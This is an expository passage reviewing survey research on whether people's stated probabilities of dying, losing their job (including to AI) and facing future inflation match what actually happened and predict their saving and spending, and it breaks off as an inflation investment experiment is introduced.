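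Other follow-ups also find that people who give themselves lower chances of survival die at higher rates. *Subjective life expectancy is a risk factor for perceived health status* reports that, after allowing for people's ratings of their own health, those who had given themselves no chance of reaching the target age died at 2.1 times the rate of those who had said 90 to 100%. For those who had said 50 to 60%, the death rate was 1.4 times that of the 90 to 100% group. Fennell (2023), in *The Predictive Validity of Subjective Survival Probabilities Among Older Adults With Pain*, followed 7,075 HRS respondents from 2000 and found that people in pain were more likely to be both pessimistic and right. This result is weaker than it sounds, because we would expect it of any group that both dies sooner and expects to.

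General gloom, or the poverty and illness that can cause it, probably explains some of the predictive power of survival answers. Choi, Kim and Yoo (2020), in *Subjective expectations for future and mortality among middle-aged and older adults*, followed 9,844 people in Korea for up to ten years. Those with negative expectations about their own lives died at a 65% higher rate. Those with negative expectations about their country also died at a higher rate, by 20%, though opinions of the national economy aren't assessments of one's own health. The link with personal expectations was much stronger, so gloom is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

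### Elder's criticism

Elder accepts that the answers predict deaths but objects that they don't reflect the steep rise in the yearly risk of dying as people age. For an American man in 1992, that risk was under 2% at age 65 and over 12% at 85.

To see whether people take into account that the risk of dying rises with age, Elder compared their answers with what they would say if they thought the risk stayed constant. At a constant risk, a 65-year-old's chance of reaching 85 would be the square of the chance of reaching 75, because each decade would carry the same chance of survival. In the life tables, men of 65 have a 74% chance of reaching 75, and squaring it gives 54%. Their chance of reaching 85 is only 33%, because the risk rises. Among the 817 people aged 65 who answered both questions, the stated chance of reaching 85 was on average only 4 percentage points below the square of the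 stated chance of reaching 75. Nearly half gave answers that implied a constant or falling risk.

Researchers call this *flatness bias*: people's survival answers vary too little with age and with how far ahead the question looks. It shows up in other ways as well:

- As people get closer to 75, their chance of reaching it should rise. In the life tables it rose by 0.91 points with each year of age, while respondents' own answers rose by 0.01 points.
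- Between 1992 and 2004, the life table chance of reaching 75 rose from 70% to 76% for people aged 55 to 65. The average answer went from 64% to 65%.
- Nearly 30% of respondents under 65 gave the same chance for reaching 75 and 85, as if nobody died in between. (Rounding may account for some of these.)

The errors were largest among the very old. In 1993 a companion survey, later merged into the HRS, began asking older people about a target age 11 to 15 years away. Elder checked who was still alive after 11 years:

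| Age when asked | Stated chance | Life table | Alive after 11 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65–69 | 54% | 51% | 71% |
| 70–74 | 51% | 37% | 56% |
| 75–79 | 38% | 21% | 42% |
| 80–84 | 33% | 9% | 25% |
| 85–89 | 31% | 3% | 9% |

Most respondents had not yet reached their target age, so the last column should be higher than an accurate forecast. Yet among people in their eighties, it was lower than their stated chances. In the oldest group, the gap between the answers of eventual survivors and the others had also nearly disappeared, at 34% and 31%.

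Elder then tested whether the answers or a life table better predicted deaths. Among people over 65, a model using only the answers had a pseudo R-squared of 0.02, one using only the life table had 0.11, and one using both had 0.12.

In 2006 the HRS tested whether people misjudge their chances of survival because they don't know the statistics. Interviewers asked a tenth of its respondents how many out of 100 people of their age and sex would reach the target age, gave them the life table figure, and then asked again for their own chance. Those under 65 had guessed about 10 points too low, so the figure was good news for most of them. On average, each point by which the figure exceeded their guess raised their own answer by 0.03 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The respondents apparently saw no reason why a fact about people their age should change what they expected for themselves.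 They may also not have wanted to contradict an answer they had given a few minutes earlier.

Later work supports much of the criticism. *A Tale of Two Pathways to Gompertz Mortality* (2026) describes it as well established that people underestimate their chances of survival at younger ages and overestimate them at older ages. Bago d'Uva and colleagues also found that men over 60 did not raise their stated chances of reaching 75 as they approached that age.

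### What can be said for the answers

The life table predicts survival among older people better than their own answers do, partly because the sample covers a wide range of ages. It gives an 88-year-old a much lower chance than a 66-year-old. But it gives every 66-year-old woman the same chance, so it can't be used to tell which of them will die first. Their answers help a little with this. In Elder's model, which includes both forecasts, an answer 10 points higher still went with a survival rate 1.4 points higher. A sensible forecaster would start from the life table and use the answer to adjust it slightly.

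Bago d'Uva and colleagues report a later estimate by Elder that little more than a third of the variation in answers reflects how people think their own chances of survival differ from the average. This makes any one person's answer unreliable, but random errors tend to cancel out in a large group. A 2011 study by Delavande and Rohwedder, which Bago d'Uva and colleagues also discuss, found that the answers rose with wealth much as actual survival did.

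People also seem to learn about ageing as they get older. The answers of respondents under 66 typically implied a 70% chance of surviving from 75 to 85. People aged 70 to 74 were asked directly about reaching 85, and their typical answer was 50%, which is still above the life table figure but much closer to it.

Even so, people's stated chances of survival don't match actual survival rates well, especially among people in their eighties. *Subjective, Objective, and Observed Long-term Survival* found that HRS respondents' answers agreed with an objective clinical estimate only about half the time, and that clinical calculators were more accurate than the respondents.

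But Elder's criticism is about accuracy, and a flat answer can be sincere. It is hard to work out how a rising risk adds up over twenty years, and people with stronger cognitive skills gave chances of reaching 75 that were closer to the life table. Elder also looked at the US youth survey in which teenagers greatly overestimated their risk of dying. Low survival answers were most common among teenagers with low scores on an aptitude test, although almost all of them could expect to survive. Dread alone would not explain this pattern, which suggests that many of them misunderstood the question or the size of the risk.

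### Saving, retirement and pensions

People who expect to die soon have less reason to save for old age or to delay claiming a pension in return for larger payments. If people's survival answers reflect beliefs they act on, those answers should predict these choices.

Elder's review of earlier work cites one study that found no link between survival answers and how fast retired people spent their savings. Other studies it cites had mixed results on retirement, wealth and the age at which people claimed Social Security.

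Elder himself tested whether people who expect to live longer hold more shares. On standard theory they should, because investors with more years ahead can tolerate more ups and downs. People who gave themselves less than a 10% chance of reaching 75 held 9% of their wealth in shares and mutual funds, compared with 19% among those who said 90 to 99%. Most of this gap arose because richer and better-educated people both own more shares and expect longer lives. After Elder allowed for wealth and other differences, people who said 100% held only about 2 percentage points more of their wealth in shares than people who said 0%. He tentatively concluded that survival beliefs affect investment, but an effect that small could easily come from some difference he hadn't measured.

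Heimer, Myrseth and Schoenle, in *YOLO*, looked at younger people too. They asked nearly 5,000 Americans aged 28, 38, 48, 58, 68 or 78 for their chance of living another one, two, five or ten years. Younger people underestimated their chances, while the oldest overestimated their chance of living another ten years. Men aged 38, for instance, underestimated their chance of surviving the next year by more than 10 percentage points.

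Part of that error must come from the scale, because people can barely overestimate a chance that is already above 99%. But Heimer and colleagues also asked people what age they expected to live to, a question with no such ceiling, and found the same pattern with smaller errors. Women aged 28 expected to live to 84, while the official projection was 86.

They attribute the pattern to which causes of death people think of. Younger people gave more weight to rare events such as plane crashes, and older people thought more about health and normal ageing. Showing half of the respondents the official survival figures made little difference to their answers, much as in the HRS experiment.

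People with larger errors were more likely to save nothing, even after allowing for income and education. This link was at least as strong as the one between saving and financial literacy. It is better evidence that people act on their beliefs than the small effect on shareholding, but it is still a correlation. An impatient or disorganised person might both save little and give a careless answer.

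Heimer and colleagues then put the survey beliefs into a model of saving over a lifetime. Compared with simulated savers who used the official death rates, those with the survey beliefs reached retirement with 10% less in savings, and then consumed 12% less during retirement because they overestimated how long they would live. These figures show how much the errors would matter if people planned as the model assumes, but not whether real people saved less for this reason.

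*Survival Pessimism and the Limited Demand for Annuities*, a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of O'Dea and Sturrock's work, suggests that pessimism could also help explain why few retirees buy an *annuity*, which converts savings into an income for life. A fairly priced annuity looks like a bad deal to someone who underestimates their lifespan by ten years.

People who relied on their stated chances of survival would often choose badly. Bago d'Uva and colleagues analysed a simplified decision about whether to pay for protection against the cost of a long life. At almost any price, people would have been better off using the average survival rate than the chance they stated.

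## Checking job-loss answers against dismissals and spending

Job loss is the cleanest test of whether ordinary people's probabilities contain real knowledge. Researchers can ask workers for the percent chance of losing their job in the next 12 months and find out a year later what happened, whereas they may wait twenty years to learn whether people in their fifties live to 75. Job loss is also common enough to study, and it happens to some workers and not others. Workers have private information, such as whether the firm has just lost its biggest customer or whether the boss wants them gone. The test's main weakness is that losing a job is harder to define than dying.

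Stephens (2003), in *Job Loss Expectations, Realizations, and Household Consumption Behavior*, found that workers in the HRS who gave themselves a higher chance of losing their job lost it more often, even after he controlled for the usual demographic differences. They were also more likely to expect their earnings to fall, so their answers to the two questions were consistent.

Hendren (2017), in *Knowledge of Future Job Loss and Implications for Unemployment Insurance*, used 26,640 answers from HRS workers under 65. On average, workers put their chance of losing their job at 15.7%, about five times the 3.1% who lost their job involuntarily in the next 12 months. But Hendren's figures imply that workers who went on to lose their jobs had said about 35% on average, compared with about 15% for the rest.

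He then fitted a straight line to the individual answers:

chance of losing the job = *a* + 0.084 × (stated chance) + terms for age, sex, region, year, industry, occupation, pay and time in the job

The multiplier would be 1 if answers were perfectly calibrated and there were no other terms. It was 0.084, so a worker who said 50% was about 4 percentage points more likely to lose the job than a similar worker who said 0%. That is roughly triple the risk, since about 1.9% of those who said 0% lost their jobs. The multiplier was similar for workers with below-average pay (0.075) and above-average pay (0.096). By contrast, among the least educated women, answers about survival barely predicted who died.

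### What counts as losing a job

HRS interviewers learn about job losses by asking people up to two years later, and people forget or may be embarrassed. Pettinicchi and Vellekoop (2019), in *Job Loss Expectations, Durable Consumption and Household Finances*, avoided this by linking 19,670 Dutch survey answers to monthly records of employment contracts and benefits. The average stated chance was 17.7%. Whether that was too high depends on which of these events the workers had in mind:

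| What happened within 12 months | Share of workers |
|---|---|
| New contract with the same firm | 3.8% |
| New job at another firm | 6.7% |
| Unemployed and receiving benefits | 3.8% |
| Out of work without unemployment benefits | 7.6% |
| Contract ended, all cases | 21.9% |

If every ended contract counts as a job loss, workers were slightly too optimistic. Leaving out cases where the worker got a new contract with the same firm lowers the rate to 18.1%, almost exactly what workers had said on average. But if only unemployment with benefits counts, their average answer was nearly five times too high, as in the HRS. About a quarter of Dutch workers had temporary or flexible contracts, so some of them may well have thought of a contract running out as losing a job, but few people would think of leaving for a better job that way. The answers were much more closely related to unemployment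 with benefits than to the other events, which suggests that most workers were thinking of something like dismissal.

A similar problem affects the best-known case in which average answers matched outcomes. Dominitz and Manski (1996), in *Perceptions of Economic Insecurity*, reported that in 1994 the average stated chance of job loss was 15% among men and 21% among women. In a new sample in 1995, 18% of men and 18% of women had been out of work and looking for a job at some time in the past year. But that count includes people who had quit or had only just started looking for work. Dominitz and Manski also counted anyone already unemployed as having a 100% chance of job loss, which adds about 4 points to the average. The match is therefore weak evidence that workers knew how high the risk was.

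In the same survey, the mean answer over both years was 18% but the median was 5%. At least half of the sample therefore gave a fairly realistic figure or a lower one, and a minority with high answers pulled up the mean.

Two other studies confirm that the answers rank workers correctly but exaggerate the differences between them. *Job Loss, Subjective Expectations and Household Spending* (Penrose and La Cava, 2021), written for the Reserve Bank of Australia, used 114,822 answers from HILDA, a survey that interviews the same Australian households every year. Actual job loss rose with the stated chance but was lower than it all along the scale. It was still lower on average when workers who had left voluntarily were also counted. *Subjective Unemployment Expectations and (Self-)Insurance* (Hartmann and Leth-Petersen, 2023) linked the answers of 11,511 Danes to official records and found that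 most people overestimated their risk.

The Dutch results need converting before they can be compared with the others. Pettinicchi and Vellekoop report that each extra stated point went with 1.46 extra points of unemployment risk. That can't be a change in probability, because someone who said 100% would then be 146 points more likely to become unemployed than someone who said 0%. The published numbers look like raw coefficients from a *probit* model, which turns a score into a probability along an S-shaped curve. If so, each extra stated point near the average went with about 0.12 extra points of risk for unemployment with benefits and 0.26 for the end of any contract.

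| Survey | Event counted | Extra risk for each extra 10 points stated |
|---|---|---|
| United States (HRS) | Involuntary job loss | 0.8 points |
| Australia | Job loss | 0.9 to 1.8 points |
| Netherlands | Unemployment with benefits | about 1.2 points |
| Netherlands | End of any contract | about 2.6 points |
| Denmark | Unemployment with benefits | about 3 points |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the researchers asked slightly different questions and adjusted for different factors. The Danish question, for instance, was about having "a period without a job". But every figure is positive and far below the 10 points we would expect if people's answers were literally accurate.

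### What workers know

A gloomy person might give high answers every year and also be a less valued employee. Their answers would then predict job loss even if they knew nothing about their own risk. Researchers can test this by comparing each person's answers across years, which removes the effect of a fixed temperament. When Penrose and La Cava did so, the extra risk for each stated point fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. Hendren's multiplier fell from 0.08 to about 0.07. The answers therefore predict job loss mostly because people raise them when their own risk goes up.

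In Australia, workers who lost their jobs had put the chance of job loss increasingly high over the two years before. A year after the loss, their estimates were back to where they had started, so losing a job didn't make people permanently more pessimistic about keeping the next one.

The University of Copenhagen's *Expecting to Lose Your Job Makes You Save More* (2025) describes later work by Hartmann indicating that people see their own risk of job loss as higher after a colleague, relative or former classmate loses a job. A colleague's dismissal is evidence about the firm, but a relative's may do little more than frighten the worker unless the relative is in the same trade.

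In *Subjective Earnings Risk*, Caplin, Gregory and colleagues (2026) asked people about their future earnings, including what would happen if they quit or were fired. The uncertainty people described was many times smaller than economists usually estimate, even for workers with similar backgrounds and job histories. One reason may be that economists count as risk many changes that workers can see coming. So although people exaggerate the chance of dismissal, they don't see their future earnings as highly uncertain overall.

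Hendren mainly wanted to explain why hardly anyone sells private insurance against job loss. Suppose 90 of 100 workers have a 2% chance of losing their job, the other 10 have a 20% chance, and only the workers know which group they are in. A policy that pays $10,000 costs the insurer $380 per worker on average, but it is worth only about $200 to a worker in the safe group. If the safe workers decline to buy, the cost per customer rises to $2,000, a problem economists call *adverse selection*.

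Hendren estimated from the HRS answers that an insurer would have to charge at least 70% more than the fair value of the policy, and probably over 300% more, to break even. He estimated that workers would pay only about 16 to 60% extra, depending on the method. One firm that sold such policies, PayCheck Guardian, stopped in 2009, and industry consultants blamed customers who knew their own situation better than the insurer could. Hendren's calculation can't independently confirm the survey answers because it starts from them, but the failure of actual policies is consistent with workers knowing as much as the answers suggest.

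### Why the answers are too high

Part of the excess probably comes from mistaken answers, which push the average up when an event is rare. Hendren gives this as one reason not to treat the HRS answers as people's true beliefs. People may also shift all their answers towards the middle of the scale, which psychologists call *conservatism*. But Penrose and La Cava point out that simple conservatism would make the overestimate shrink as the real risk rises, whereas in Australia it grew.

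Workers who fear dismissal may also prevent it by finding another job first or working harder to keep their current one. A stated 30% could then have been a fair estimate of the risk if the worker had done nothing.

General pessimism is at most part of the explanation, because unemployed Australians tended to overestimate their chance of finding work. Still, people who were too pessimistic about losing a job were slightly more inclined to be too pessimistic about finding one. Workers overestimated their risk of losing a job by more during the 2001 downturn and the global financial crisis. They may have been influenced by the public mood, or they may have known that dismissals were rising but not by how much.

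### Spending after an expected loss

If workers believe their answers about job loss, those answers should also predict what they do with their money. The standard theory of consumption implies a way to test this. It assumes that households base their spending on the income they expect over a lifetime, so they should change their spending when they learn something new about that income, not when something they expected happens.

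The more strongly people expect to lose a job, the less their spending should fall when they lose it. Consider a household that would have to spend 10% less in the long run if its main earner were dismissed. If it sees no chance of this, it makes the whole cut after the dismissal. If it sees a 50% chance, in the simplest version of the theory it is already spending 5% less and has only another 5% to cut. If the earner keeps the job, spending goes back up. A household that was certain of the loss has made the whole cut in advance.

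In the HRS, Stephens found that losing a job clearly reduced household consumption, but hardly less for those who had expected it. In Australia, the cuts were if anything larger after an expected loss. Penrose and La Cava estimated that becoming unemployed reduced grocery spending by about 5% when the household head had put the chance of job loss at zero, and by about 8% when the head had put it at 100%. For total spending, the falls were about 5% and 7%.

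These estimates are too imprecise to be strong evidence against the theory. If total spending did not fall at all among people who expected to lose their job, the difference would be 5 points in the direction the theory predicts. Penrose and La Cava estimated 2 points in the opposite direction, with a margin of error of about 14 points, so the theory's prediction is well inside the range. The prediction is at the edge of the range for groceries and just outside it for restaurant meals.

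Another problem is that the regression compares each household's spending in the year of unemployment with its own average over all years. A household that foresaw the loss and cut back a year earlier would still be below its average when the loss came, so it would look much like one taken by surprise.

### Acting in advance

Looking at what people do before they lose their jobs avoids some of these problems. Hendren did this with a separate survey that follows American families but doesn't ask for probabilities. People who would be unemployed a year later had already cut their food spending by 2.7% compared with others, while they still had jobs and before their income had fallen. Their spending dropped by another 7 to 8% when they became unemployed. This fits his estimate that people get about 80% of the information about a job loss in the year before it happens, so even a household that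 follows the theory would make most of its cuts late.

In the HRS, he could connect behaviour to the answers themselves. Spouses of workers who put their risk of job loss above 50% were about 2 percentage points more likely to have started work since the previous interview than spouses of workers who said 0%. That is a large difference, because only 3.9% of all spouses had started work. Workers' answers from two years earlier didn't predict this, as they should have if insecure workers simply tend to have partners who move in and out of work. The link was just as strong among workers who ended up keeping their jobs, whose spouses can't have been reacting to an actual dismissal.

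Hurd and Rohwedder (2013), in *Expectations and Household Spending*, tracked Americans' monthly spending during and after the Great Recession. They estimated that a rise in someone's stated chance of unemployment from 0 to 100% would cut their spending on clothing by about 14%, on personal care by 12%, and on dining out and other entertainment by 11%. The effect on total spending was hard to detect, since people can't easily change their rent or car payments from month to month. In the Australian data, people who kept their jobs cut total spending by 4% over the same range, with no clear change in groceries or restaurant meals.

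Pettinicchi and Vellekoop checked Dutch workers' behaviour against car registrations and bank balances. Workers who expected to lose their jobs were about as likely as others to buy a car, but less likely to buy a new one. If the published figures are again raw coefficients, a worker certain of losing the job was about half as likely to buy a new car as one who saw no risk. Each extra percentage point in the stated chance of job loss went with about €8 more in savings that year. A household whose main earner said 50% would have saved about €400 more than one whose main earner said 0%, nearly as much as the average household saved in total.

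Danes who saw a higher risk of losing their job were slightly more likely to belong to an unemployment insurance fund, by 0.3 percentage points for every 10 points of stated risk. The subsidies are so generous that most workers join anyway, so beliefs can make little difference to membership. Those who saw a higher risk also held more money in the bank, but this was clear only among people who were unlikely to be short of cash.

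### Why spending responds so little

All these effects are smaller than we would expect if people believed their stated numbers. A worker earning the Dutch sample's average wage of about €40,000 would lose about €5,700 before tax over six months on unemployment benefits. Someone who believed they had a 50% chance of this would have good reason to save more than €400, though a working spouse or existing savings would reduce the need.

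Noisy answers explain much of the gap. Suppose workers' real beliefs differ only as much as their actual risks do. In Australia, the real belief of a worker who says 50% would then be about 5 to 9 percentage points higher than that of a worker who says 0%. In the household from the earlier example, the spending cut after dismissal would be smaller by only 0.5 to 0.9 percentage points, not 5, and a test with a margin of error of 14 points could not detect that. The failed spending test is therefore evidence against taking a stated 50% literally, but we can learn little from it about whether the worker sincerely believes the risk is higher than usual.

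Noise can't be the only explanation, because spending also responds weakly to risk that researchers measure without asking workers. *Impact of Occupational Unemployment Risk on Household Spending* used unemployment risk in each worker's occupation and found no large effect on spending. However, occupation-wide risk leaves out what workers know about their own firm, so it may be a poor measure of what they expect.

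Some households may sincerely expect a dismissal but save nothing because all their income goes on rent and food. Penrose and La Cava found that households short of ready money cut their spending more when they became unemployed, and the Danish savings result is consistent with this.

The standard theory may also be wrong about how people handle bad news that they fully expect. *Consumer Spending During Unemployment* (Ganong and Noel, 2019) studied Americans whose unemployment benefits ran out, which recipients can see coming for months. Their spending fell by 11% at that point, more than when they had lost their jobs, according to *Unemployment and models of U.S. consumption*, a summary by the research group Equitable Growth. It still fell by less than it would have if they had simply spent whatever income came in.

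If people fail to prepare even for a date they could look up, their failure to prepare for a dismissal doesn't show that they were insincere when they called it likely. The actions they did take in advance are better evidence, and they suggest that people's real beliefs are much less extreme than the probabilities they stated.

### Losing work to AI

Surveys about AI and jobs are closer to the subject of AI risk, but most measure something less precise than the percent chance of losing one's job. The Boston Fed's *Worker survey* summarises two 2026 briefs based on questions added to the Survey of Consumer Expectations in December 2024 and December 2025. Over that year, the share of workers concerned about losing their own job to AI rose from 5% to just over 10%. In 2025, 60% expected AI-related layoffs or a fall in the number of workers in their industry. The two figures are compatible, since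 an industry can lose a few workers while most people in it keep their jobs.

The Boston Fed brief *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers’ Expectations* found that worried workers were about 8 percentage points more likely than others to expect to save a smaller share of their earnings in the coming year, after the researchers adjusted for income, recent saving and other differences. If worry led workers to save as a precaution, the difference would go the other way. The worried group was small, since the whole panel has only about 1,300 household heads.

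A sincere belief could produce this result. Workers who expect to lose their job within months also expect to have less money to save, and some may already have been in financial trouble. General gloom could also produce it by making people answer both questions more pessimistically. The link became slightly weaker when the researchers accounted for whether people could still afford what they had bought a year earlier. The survey can't separate these explanations because it recorded worries and plans rather than probabilities and actions.

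Two experiments tried to change what people believed. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes one of them, in which the political scientists Menon and Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults in March 2024. They told three groups that experts expected AI to be capable of replacing workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 and 2060 respectively, and gave a fourth group no date. People then estimated when their own and others' jobs would be automated, and rated how worried they were. The dates barely changed their estimates or their support for retraining and a basic income. Only the group told 2060 became significantly more worried, perhaps because people found that forecast easier to believe.

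In *Expecting job replacement by GenAI*, a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, Aoki, Park and colleagues (2025) got people to change their estimates much more easily. They collected 4,144 responses from full-time employees in the United States and Japan. They told some that AI could replace 14% of current jobs and others 47%, and asked both before and after what share of jobs AI would replace. People in both countries revised their answers, though they may have either learned from the figure they were given or just repeated it.

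Respondents in this experiment gave percentages for society, not for their own jobs. A worker can expect AI to replace 30% of jobs and still feel safe in their own. The outcomes were also only forecasts and intentions. Japanese workers who raised their estimates became more willing to use AI at work, while Americans who raised theirs did not but did expect weaker demand for labour.

Only a study from Luxembourg, *Threats of AI?*, looked at something people had done. Lee, Martin and Nguyen-Thi asked workers how they saw the risk that AI and other advanced technologies would replace their jobs or tasks, and compared their answers with their contributions to voluntary pension plans. Workers who saw more risk contributed more, mainly those in less stable jobs. The researchers tried to isolate cause and effect with *instrumental variables*, a method that relies on a factor that changes people's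 perceptions but doesn't affect their saving in any other way. Pension money is usually locked away until retirement, so this kind of saving makes more sense for someone who fears a shorter or worse-paid career than for someone who fears dismissal.

| Study | What people reported about AI | What the researchers compared it with |
|---|---|---|
| Boston Fed | Worry about their own job | Plans to save less |
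| Menon and Zhang | Date of automation, and worry | Support for policies |
| Aoki and colleagues | Share of all jobs replaced | Economic forecasts and plans to use AI |
| Lee and colleagues | Perceived risk to jobs and tasks | Pension contributions |

None of the four compared people's answers with whether they later lost a job to AI. That would be harder than checking answers about job loss in general, because a firm that cuts staff may not say whether AI was the reason, and a check on lost jobs would miss young people who can't get hired because of AI.

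## Checking inflation answers against prices and investment choices

Inflation differs from death and job loss because everyone in a country faces much the same outcome. A worker may know that her firm is about to close, but hardly anyone has private information about where national prices are heading. Families buy different things, so their costs rise at somewhat different rates, but this explains little about their forecasts. Armantier, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2015), in *Inflation Expectations and Behavior*, asked some Americans about "the rate of inflation" and others about the prices of things they usually buy. The average forecasts were 3.8% and 4.3%, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

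People still disagree widely. In the same sample, the median forecast was 3%, and the middle half of forecasts spanned 3 percentage points. Most of this disagreement must come from what people have noticed, remembered or assumed, and some of it follows party lines.

Everyone who forecasts inflation for a given year is forecasting the same outcome, so researchers can't test discrimination. They can only compare forecasts with inflation over many years and check whether people act on their answers. Extinction is also a shared outcome, but it doesn't recur each year, so researchers can't compare forecasts with a series of outcomes.

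### Spreading 100 points over ranges

Inflation can take many values, so a single percent chance can't describe what someone expects. The New York Fed's Survey of Consumer Expectations (SCE) therefore asks for the chances of a range of outcomes, as Armantier, Topa and colleagues (2017) describe in *An Overview of the Survey of Consumer Expectations*. Respondents first say whether they expect inflation or deflation over the next 12 months and give their best guess of the rate. They then divide 100 points among ten ranges, five for inflation (0 to 2%, 2 to 4%, 4 to 8%, 8 to 12%, and 12% or more) and the same five for deflation. A running total on the screen helps them reach 100.

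Suppose two people answer like this and give no points to the other ranges:

| Inflation over the next 12 months | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2% | 20 | 0 |
| 2 to 4% | 50 | 100 |
| 4 to 8% | 30 | 0 |

The simplest way to find Anna's expected inflation is to place each group of points in the middle of its range, which gives 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 + 0.3 × 6 = 3.5%. Her uncertainty is the *interquartile range*, the width of the middle half of her probabilities. If she spreads her points evenly within each range, a quarter of them lie below 2.2% and three quarters below 4.7%, so her uncertainty is 2.5 percentage points. Ben's expected inflation is 3%, and his uncertainty is 1 percentage point, from 2.5% to 3.5%.

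The New York Fed's economists instead fit a curve to each person's answers. For someone who uses three or more ranges, they use a flexible curve with a single hump, which gives Anna an expected inflation of about 3.3% and an uncertainty of about 2 percentage points. They use a triangle for two neighbouring ranges and a flat line for one, so Ben's figures stay the same. Fewer than 2% of respondents give answers that fit none of these shapes.

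The headline figure is the median of respondents' expected inflation. The New York Fed's *Survey of Consumer Expectations (SCE)* page explains that the figure is a median because the bank doesn't remove extreme answers. For questions whose answers must fall between 0 and 100, such as the chance of losing a job, the bank reports the mean.

People's best guesses would be easier to collect, but some people may give the most likely rate and others an average of the possibilities. The curve lets researchers calculate the same measure for everyone. It also separates uncertainty from disagreement. If half the country put all their points on 0 to 2% and the other half put all theirs on 8 to 12%, each person would be nearly certain, but the two halves would disagree widely.

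### How the ranges shape the answers

The ranges themselves influence what people say. Becker, Duersch and Eife (2023), in *Measuring Inflation Expectations*, gave about 1,300 Americans one of 13 versions of the question in December 2021, when annual inflation was about 7%. Some versions moved all the ranges up or down, and others stretched or squeezed them. Uncertainty in this table is the standard deviation of each person's curve, averaged over respondents:

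| Version of the question | Lowest and highest boundaries | Average forecast | Average uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved down 12 points | −24% and 0% | −0.3% | 3.8 |
| Moved down 4 points | −16% and 8% | 4.3% | 3.3 |
| SCE ranges | −12% and 12% | 5.6% | 3.1 |
| Moved up 4 points | −8% and 16% | 6.6% | 3.4 |
| Moved up 12 points | 0% and 24% | 8.2% | 3.5 |
| Twice as wide | −24% and 24% | 6.2% | 6.1 |
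| Four times as wide | −48% and 48% | 11.0% | 8.9 |

Arithmetic explains part of this. On the lowest scale, someone who expected 6% could only choose "0% or more", which the researchers treated as a range from 0 to 8% with a midpoint of 4%. But if everyone had put all their points there, the average would have been 4%. The actual average was below zero, so many people gave points to falling prices in a year when prices were rising fast. They probably took the scale as a hint about which rates were plausible, much as people may have done when the Forecasting Research Institute asked about extinction in two formats.

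Doubling the width of the ranges also doubled people's stated uncertainty, although neither the economy nor what they knew about it had changed.

In *On Eliciting Subjective Probability Distributions of Expectations*, Boctor, Coibion and colleagues (2024) compared answers to the usual question, which uses ranges, with answers to a question built around scenarios. The two formats gave different results for expected inflation. For unemployment, the same person's two answers also differed, but by less.

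Gorodnichenko and Coibion (2025), in *What's happening with inflation expectations?*, argue that the SCE's fixed ranges, centred on zero, hold forecasts down when inflation rises. They also object that the median ignores how high the highest forecasts are, and that people who stay in the panel start to pay attention to inflation, so their answers are typically about 2 points lower in their third month than in their first.

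Armantier and colleagues, who designed the survey, defended some of these choices in 2017. They acknowledged that people learn from taking part, and found that the typical respondent's forecast moved by nearly 1.4 points between the first and second surveys. But they argued that a change in the median still reflects a real change in opinion, because the mix of new and experienced respondents stays the same from month to month. That is a reasonable defence of using the survey to track changes in expectations, but not of using it to measure their level. They also reported that most people could answer in percentages and that their answers largely obeyed the laws of probability. Neither finding answers the objection about the ranges, although respondents also give a best guess without any ranges to choose from.

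Another criticism is that some people can't express their views in this format. Comerford (2022), in *Response Bias in Survey Measures of Expectations*, compared the points people assigned with their simple answer of "inflation" or "deflation" in nearly 118,000 SCE responses from 2013 to 2020. The two contradicted each other in 6.1% of cases. The share was 11.0% among respondents with low scores on a short maths test and 4.3% among the rest. A third of "deflation" answers came with points that implied rising prices.

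Some of these contradictions probably come from the familiar misuse of 50. The first range on the screen is inflation of 12% or more, and 1.8% of answers gave it exactly 50 points. People with low maths scores were more than three times as likely as other respondents to do this, and 4.5% of them skipped the ranges altogether, compared with 1.3% of others.

Comerford then removed the most clearly contradictory answers. In November 2020 this raised the median forecast only slightly, from 2.83% to 2.98%, but it matters more for month-to-month changes. The published median fell from 3.0% to 2.8% in August 2015, and without the contradictory answers it did not fall. So a small minority of confused answers can create an apparent shift in public opinion, even if they barely affect the median's level.

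### Forecasts and actual inflation

Households usually expected too much inflation when it was low, missed the surge that began in 2021, and then expected high inflation to last. The forecasts below come from different samples and use both means and medians, so small differences between rows mean little:

| When people answered | Forecast for the next 12 months | Actual inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2010, Armantier and colleagues' sample (mean) | 4.1% | 3.8% |
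| Early 2011, same sample (mean) | 4.8% | 2.9% |
| August 2015, SCE (median) | 2.8% | 1.1% |
| November 2020, SCE (median) | 2.8% | 6.8% |
| December 2021, Becker and colleagues' sample (mean) | 5.6% | 6.5% |
| June 2022, SCE (median) | 6.8% | 3.0% |

The forecasts were too high in four of the six cases, but the two largest errors, in 2020 and 2022, were in opposite directions. In both years people's forecasts were much closer to recent inflation than to the inflation that followed.

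French firms made a similar mistake, although they set prices themselves. Gautier, Savignac and Coibion (2025) followed them from 2020 to 2024 in *How French Firms Navigated the Inflation Surge*. Their forecasts rose more slowly than inflation in 2022, then stayed above it as inflation fell. By the end of 2024, the forecasts were back near the European Central Bank's 2% target.

Manski offers a general reason to expect such errors, which is that people learn to predict under conditions that can later change. Someone who had learned about inflation during twenty years of stable inflation had no practice predicting it during a pandemic or a war. Economists once defended the assumption of accurate expectations by comparing people to an expert pool player, who can predict where a ball will go without knowing any physics, but a pool player practises on a table that stays the same.

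By 2025 the Michigan Survey of Consumers, which asks for a single best guess, showed much higher expected inflation than the other main US household survey, the Survey of Consumer Expectations (SCE). Gorodnichenko and Coibion recalculated the SCE figure as the mean of first-time respondents' best guesses, and found that the two surveys then agreed. People expected inflation of about 5 to 6% over the coming year, whereas prices had risen by a little over 2% in the year before. The size of households' error therefore depends heavily on how researchers ask the question and combine the answers.

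Another check on accuracy is whether people judge their own uncertainty well. If they do, actual inflation should fall inside the middle half of their probability distribution about half the time. It did for 78% of Armantier and colleagues' respondents in summer 2010 and for 48% in early 2011. But these are only two outcomes, and a shock that hits everyone can make even good judgements look wrong.

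### Choosing between two investments

People can act on a forecast whether or not it is accurate. Armantier and colleagues tested whether people act on their inflation forecasts by asking for those forecasts and then offering the same people investments whose value depended on inflation. In July and August 2010, 771 members of an internet panel took part, and 734 of them did so again about five months later.

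They first gave their forecasts, without knowing that any investment choices would follow. After more than 30 other questions, they made ten choices between two investments:

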